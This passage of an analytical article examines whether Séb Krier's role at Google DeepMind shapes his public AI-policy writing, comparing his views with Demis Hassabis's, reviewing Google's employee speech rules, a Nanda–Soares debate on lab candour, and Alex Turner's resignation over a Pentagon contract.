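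Hassabis seems to welcome some of these delays. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he says "it may be a good thing" if shortages of parts such as memory chips slow AI down, because society has so much to sort out before AGI. Krier mainly uses such obstacles to argue that a sudden takeoff is unlikely.

These similarities don't show that Krier was repeating a company line. Colleagues who see the same research will often reach the same conclusions, and since Krier sometimes writes memos to executives, he may have influenced some of their views.

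Hassabis is further from Krier in his July essay, where he writes that AI's impact may be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution "at 10x the speed". If the Industrial Revolution took a century, the AI equivalent would take about ten years, which is hard to reconcile with Krier's view that courts, permits and old habits hold the economy back. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because Hassabis gives no starting date and Krier's prediction covers only this decade.

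Krier and Hassabis also treat control differently. Krier's claim that there are "no runaway scenarios" applies to AI systems that follow instructions, so it assumes that people can control them. Hassabis writes that people will need strong safeguards to keep control of systems that improve themselves, and that the field isn't currently giving itself the time to get this right.

Krier distrusts central authorities and Hassabis wants to create one, but a reader could support both of their proposals. In his bargaining essay, Krier leaves the prevention of catastrophes to the state, and Hassabis's standards body would test models for dangers of that kind, such as help with biological weapons.

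The 2026 position paper on what comes after AGI is closer to Krier's view. Its fourteen authors, who include Shane Legg, define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. According to Mentat, they expect it to arrive through a cascade of breakthroughs, and a coordinated group of human-level agents could meet their definition. Such a group resembles the patchwork of agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Krier co-wrote. The paper doesn't settle his argument about speed, though, because a cascade could take weeks or decades.

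These sources also don't show a single company view of the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Hassabis, the chief executive, called talk of it "very premature" in January, according to Stellar Moments, but by July he was writing that we stand in its foothills. The headline on the position paper describes DeepMind as arguing against it. Since Hassabis's language shifted that much in six months, agreement or disagreement with Krier at any one moment is little evidence of where the company will end up.

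### After the change of leadership

On 5 August 2026, nine days after Shapira's episode, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair and became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) discussed the change in the context of Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. There's no sign that the meme had anything to do with his move.

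Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios. Hassabis was in charge when he gave his answer in January and made his proposal in July, but Kavukcuoglu may not share those views. A statement from Kavukcuoglu or Pichai would be far better evidence of Google DeepMind's current position on a coordinated pause than anything Krier posts.

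## How does working at Google DeepMind affect what he can say?

Google's published rules don't ban employees from discussing AI in public or disagreeing with the company. But employees must not reveal confidential information or seem to speak for Google without its permission. Both limits are in Google's Code of Conduct, last updated in January 2024, and apply to social media posts and conversations with journalists. Employees must also check with their manager and the communications department before accepting a speaking engagement on the company's behalf. Google can fire employees who break the code.

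The code requires employees to avoid giving "the impression" that they speak for Google, but it doesn't require a disclaimer. Whether they give that impression depends on readers as well as on the writer's intent, as the letterhead on Lerchner's paper showed. Krier's June 2026 profile named his employer and had no disclaimer. That wasn't a clear breach, since people who list an employer aren't usually claiming to speak for it. But a policy lead who writes about AI policy can create that impression more easily than an engineer who does.

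Employees should also consult two policies, one on employee communications and one on disclosure, before communicating with anyone outside the company. Neither policy seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Krier needs approval for a podcast or an essay, or whether anyone at Google reads his drafts.

Google's conflict-of-interest rules cover employees who might gain at the company's expense, for example by investing in a competitor. Krier's readers have the opposite worry, that he might favour Google at their expense, which the rules don't address. Google also forbids employees to hedge its stock by making bets that would pay out if the share price fell. An employee who keeps shares in the company therefore has a direct stake in its success, but it is unknown whether Krier owns any.

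### One researcher's account of the limits

Bagiński and Buteau argued in a LessWrong post, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, that people at AI labs who would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed in the comments, and a critic from outside the labs answered him at length. Other commenters call the two men Neel and Nate, and what the men say about themselves fits Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at the company, and Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nanda was giving his own understanding of how large companies behave, not stating Google's policy.

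Nanda wrote that companies let employees talk to the media if they trust them not to say anything that would produce a hostile headline. Communications staff often ask for the right to edit a podcast, and the hosts have reason to agree because they may want to interview other employees later. An employee who causes trouble will probably stop getting permission. Nanda doubted that a company would fire anyone just for expressing an alarming opinion, but thought it might if they kept giving interviews after being told to stop.

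He also considered an unauthorised interview much more serious than a provocative viral tweet. If Google works this way, Krier has more freedom on X than on podcasts, even though podcast hosts announce that he is speaking for himself. Nothing shows whether Google approved or edited his conversation with Benzell and Fradkin.

Soares objected that selective candour misleads the public. Politicians look to the labs to judge whether the danger is real, and if researchers only talk hopefully about their technical work, listeners will assume that the experts have things under control. He thought a researcher could mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the race is reckless and that stopping would be better, without spending two hours denouncing the industry. If a company withdrew a researcher's permission to speak over such a remark, Soares thought the researcher should probably leave and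 explain why.

Nanda replied that this read too much into ordinary corporate caution. The people who approve interviews are supposed to avoid bad publicity, he said, and their decisions are weak evidence of how executives will act on safety. Public appearances were a small part of his work, and he thought he could do more good by influencing the company from inside. That would get harder if senior staff came to see safety researchers as troublemakers. He also thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and said that people who don't call for one may simply disagree with it.

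Soares and Nanda could both be right, because Soares is talking about the effect on listeners, while Nanda is mostly defending the company's motives. A normal media policy can still give people the wrong idea. Nanda accepted that this was a real drawback. He said people should assume that anyone who represents a large company to a big audience is holding something back, and admitted that listeners to his own interviews might draw the wrong conclusions.

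Employees may also feel more pressure than the written rules suggest. A third commenter, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, though less of it at DeepMind. In hindsight, there was often nothing concrete to fear. The fear isn't universal, though. An Anthropic employee in the same thread called the world's approach to AI reckless and said that a decades-long moratorium would be an improvement.

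Nanda suggested that people who want to change a lab's culture write internal memos and post in internal channels. Google has limited that kind of speech too. The trade publication HR Dive reported on guidelines from 2019, which the press called an about-face because Google had been known for encouraging employees to debate freely. A company spokeswoman said the guidelines followed a year of growing incivility on its internal platforms.

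### How sincere posts can still mislead

Google DeepMind could tell Krier what to say, though there's no evidence that it does, and his jokes and digressions don't read like the work of a communications office. He could also write only what he believes but leave out whatever would cause trouble at work. Or the company could have hired him partly because he already shared its views, in which case nobody would need to restrain him.

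When some employees stay silent, public posts can misrepresent what a lab's staff think, even if everyone who posts is sincere. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, half of whom hold a view that suits the company. Of those 50, 40 post their view. The other 50 are more careful, and only 10 of them post. Readers see 50 posts, 80% of which favour the company, although the staff are evenly split.

Hiring can produce the same result without anyone being careful about what they post. Suppose another hypothetical lab has 80 employees who agree with the company and 20 who don't, and half of each group post. Readers again see 40 posts in favour and 10 against, so they can't tell this lab from the evenly divided one.

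This doesn't make any particular post from either lab wrong, but it would be a mistake to count the posts and treat the total as a poll of the people who know the technology best. To correct for the silence, you'd need to know how many people had kept quiet, and outsiders rarely know that.

Krier's posts could all be honest and still give a misleading picture of his views. If he agreed with half of what Google does and mostly posted about that half, he would look like a loyal supporter. His longer pieces barely discuss Google's conduct, which is consistent with this kind of selection, but also with a lack of interest in the subject or a reasonable wish to avoid discussing colleagues' work in public.

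Krier seems to value frankness. He told Benzell and Fradkin that most AI conferences are tame and risk-averse, and that he'd like more private ones where people who strongly disagree can argue politely. But he was complaining about conferences in general and didn't say that his employer holds him back.

### Did his views come before the job?

Krier's job at Google DeepMind can't be the source of any views he held before he joined. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he had read *Marginal Revolution*, an economics blog by Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, for about 15 years. He said he discovered the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, at around the time he started reading the blog, as he moved from a French-speaking upbringing into the English-speaking world. Ten years ago, he said, he would have named John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* as the book that had influenced him most.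 These influences could plausibly have led him to prefer bargaining between neighbours to central control.

These recollections date from about 2026, however, and people often remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. Articles he wrote at the time would be better evidence, especially of whether he thought governments should restrict AI labs. The books he read don't establish his view on this, since an admirer of Mill could easily support strict rules for a technology that might kill bystanders.

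Krier became optimistic about alignment after he gave up practising law, which he did partly because of the warnings in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He says the older warnings drew on simple game-playing systems that pursued a single goal, and that language models turned out to work differently. This explanation doesn't involve his employer, and readers can check it against research on how models behave, regardless of who offers it.

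Proof that Krier held all his views before he joined Google DeepMind would address the worry that the job changed his mind, but not the suspicion that companies hire people who agree with them.

### What an insider adds

Krier knows things about AI labs that most commentators don't. He writes in his Technologik essay that executives in large organisations are more aware of bottlenecks than researchers, who see only their own part of the work. Because he acts as a go-between for lawyers and researchers, he is well placed to notice how long it takes to turn a finished model into something people use.

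But the confidentiality rules probably cover Krier's best evidence. When Benzell asked about Krier's internal work, he acknowledged in the question that Krier couldn't be specific. Readers therefore get conclusions based on inside experience, often without the examples they need to judge that experience.

Several of those conclusions also suit Google. Krier writes that speeding up alignment research with more AI is at least as good an idea as slowing down to give people more time to do it themselves. If that's true, it weakens one of the main arguments for a pause. He says deploying AI across government is one of the most effective ways to prepare institutions for what's coming. Doing so would also bring companies like Google more customers. He also thinks society already devotes a lot of resources to safety and governance.

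The essay openly discusses labs' commercial reasons for wanting their models deployed, but not Krier's own job at one of those labs.

Some of his arguments have no obvious commercial benefit. He doubts that AI will transform the economy overnight, which is unlikely to help sell it, though it does make emergency regulation look less necessary. He doesn't seem to use interviews to promote Google's products either. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he had used Opus, a model from Google's rival Anthropic, to choose an electric toothbrush.

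His employment matters most when he asks readers to trust his judgement. Anyone can check the argument that the last 5% of a process limits how much the whole can speed up, but it's much harder to check whether safety has adequate resources. On that question, his job gives him both better information and a reason to see the situation favourably.

### Does a policy lead's disclaimer count for less?

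Krier's disclaimer arguably deserves less weight than a researcher's. He helps prepare Google DeepMind's positions on the subjects he writes about, so his private opinions and the company's may have developed together. He may also know what the company is about to propose, and an essay that makes the proposal sound reasonable could help his employer even if he never hints that it is coming. A researcher who writes about consciousness in a personal capacity is usually further from the company's lobbying.

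On the other hand, a disclaimer means that the company didn't authorise the statement, and whether that is true doesn't depend on the author's job. If nobody believed policy staff when they said they were speaking for themselves, they'd have little reason to write anything their employer hadn't approved, and the public would hear less from people who understand how labs make decisions. Researchers have commercial interests too, and a scientist's statement that a model is safe may help sell it more than an essay on Coasean bargaining would.

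The disagreement is mostly about what the disclaimer is supposed to show. Krier's disclaimer is as good as a researcher's for showing that an essay isn't a company position, but it's weaker evidence that his thinking is independent of the company, because he does so much of it at work.

### Alex Turner's resignation

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, went much further than Krier has in testing what employees can say. In early 2026 he campaigned inside Google against a deal that would let the Pentagon use the company's AI for any lawful purpose, with no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Most of what follows is his own account, from an essay he published after he left.

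Turner posted his objections in an internal discussion channel, where they drew more than 125 heart reactions. He organised a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to stop any such deal, and it received about 250 signatures. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner doesn't name them, and says he never received an evaluation.

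Some of the dissent was public. Turner, Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic when the Pentagon penalised it for refusing similar terms. Dean kept his job, but the New York Times reported that the signatures made some officials warier of relying on Google. That is one reason a company might care what its employees say in public, even when they speak only for themselves.

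Google signed the deal in April anyway. According to press reports that Turner quotes, the contract says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Turner resigned without another job to go to.

While he was campaigning, he avoided talking to journalists, even off the record. After leaving, he criticised Hassabis by name for saying that the company's principles hadn't changed, even though it had dropped its explicit bans on weapons and surveillance work. He still didn't quote private conversations without permission, and he warned readers that they couldn't verify his accounts of those conversations.

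No public reply from Google to the essay has turned up. Turner quotes what he calls a common reassurance from management, that providing commercial models on industry-standard terms is "a responsible approach to supporting national security". He answers that Google probably couldn't see how the military was using the models on a classified network.

Turner's experience counts against Nanda's hope that employees can achieve more from inside, though he also mentions a case that supports it. Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Turner no longer has to please an employer, but he isn't a neutral witness either, because he has a personal reason to believe that leaving was justified.

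Turner ran into the company's limits because he wanted something its leaders didn't. Krier's published views rarely conflict with what they want. He came closest with the July meme, which seemed to clash with what Hassabis had said about a pause. It is unknown whether anyone at Google spoke to him about it. Krier says his employer seems fine with his writing so far, which may mean that Google tolerates independent commentary, or only that he hasn't yet written anything it would want to stop.
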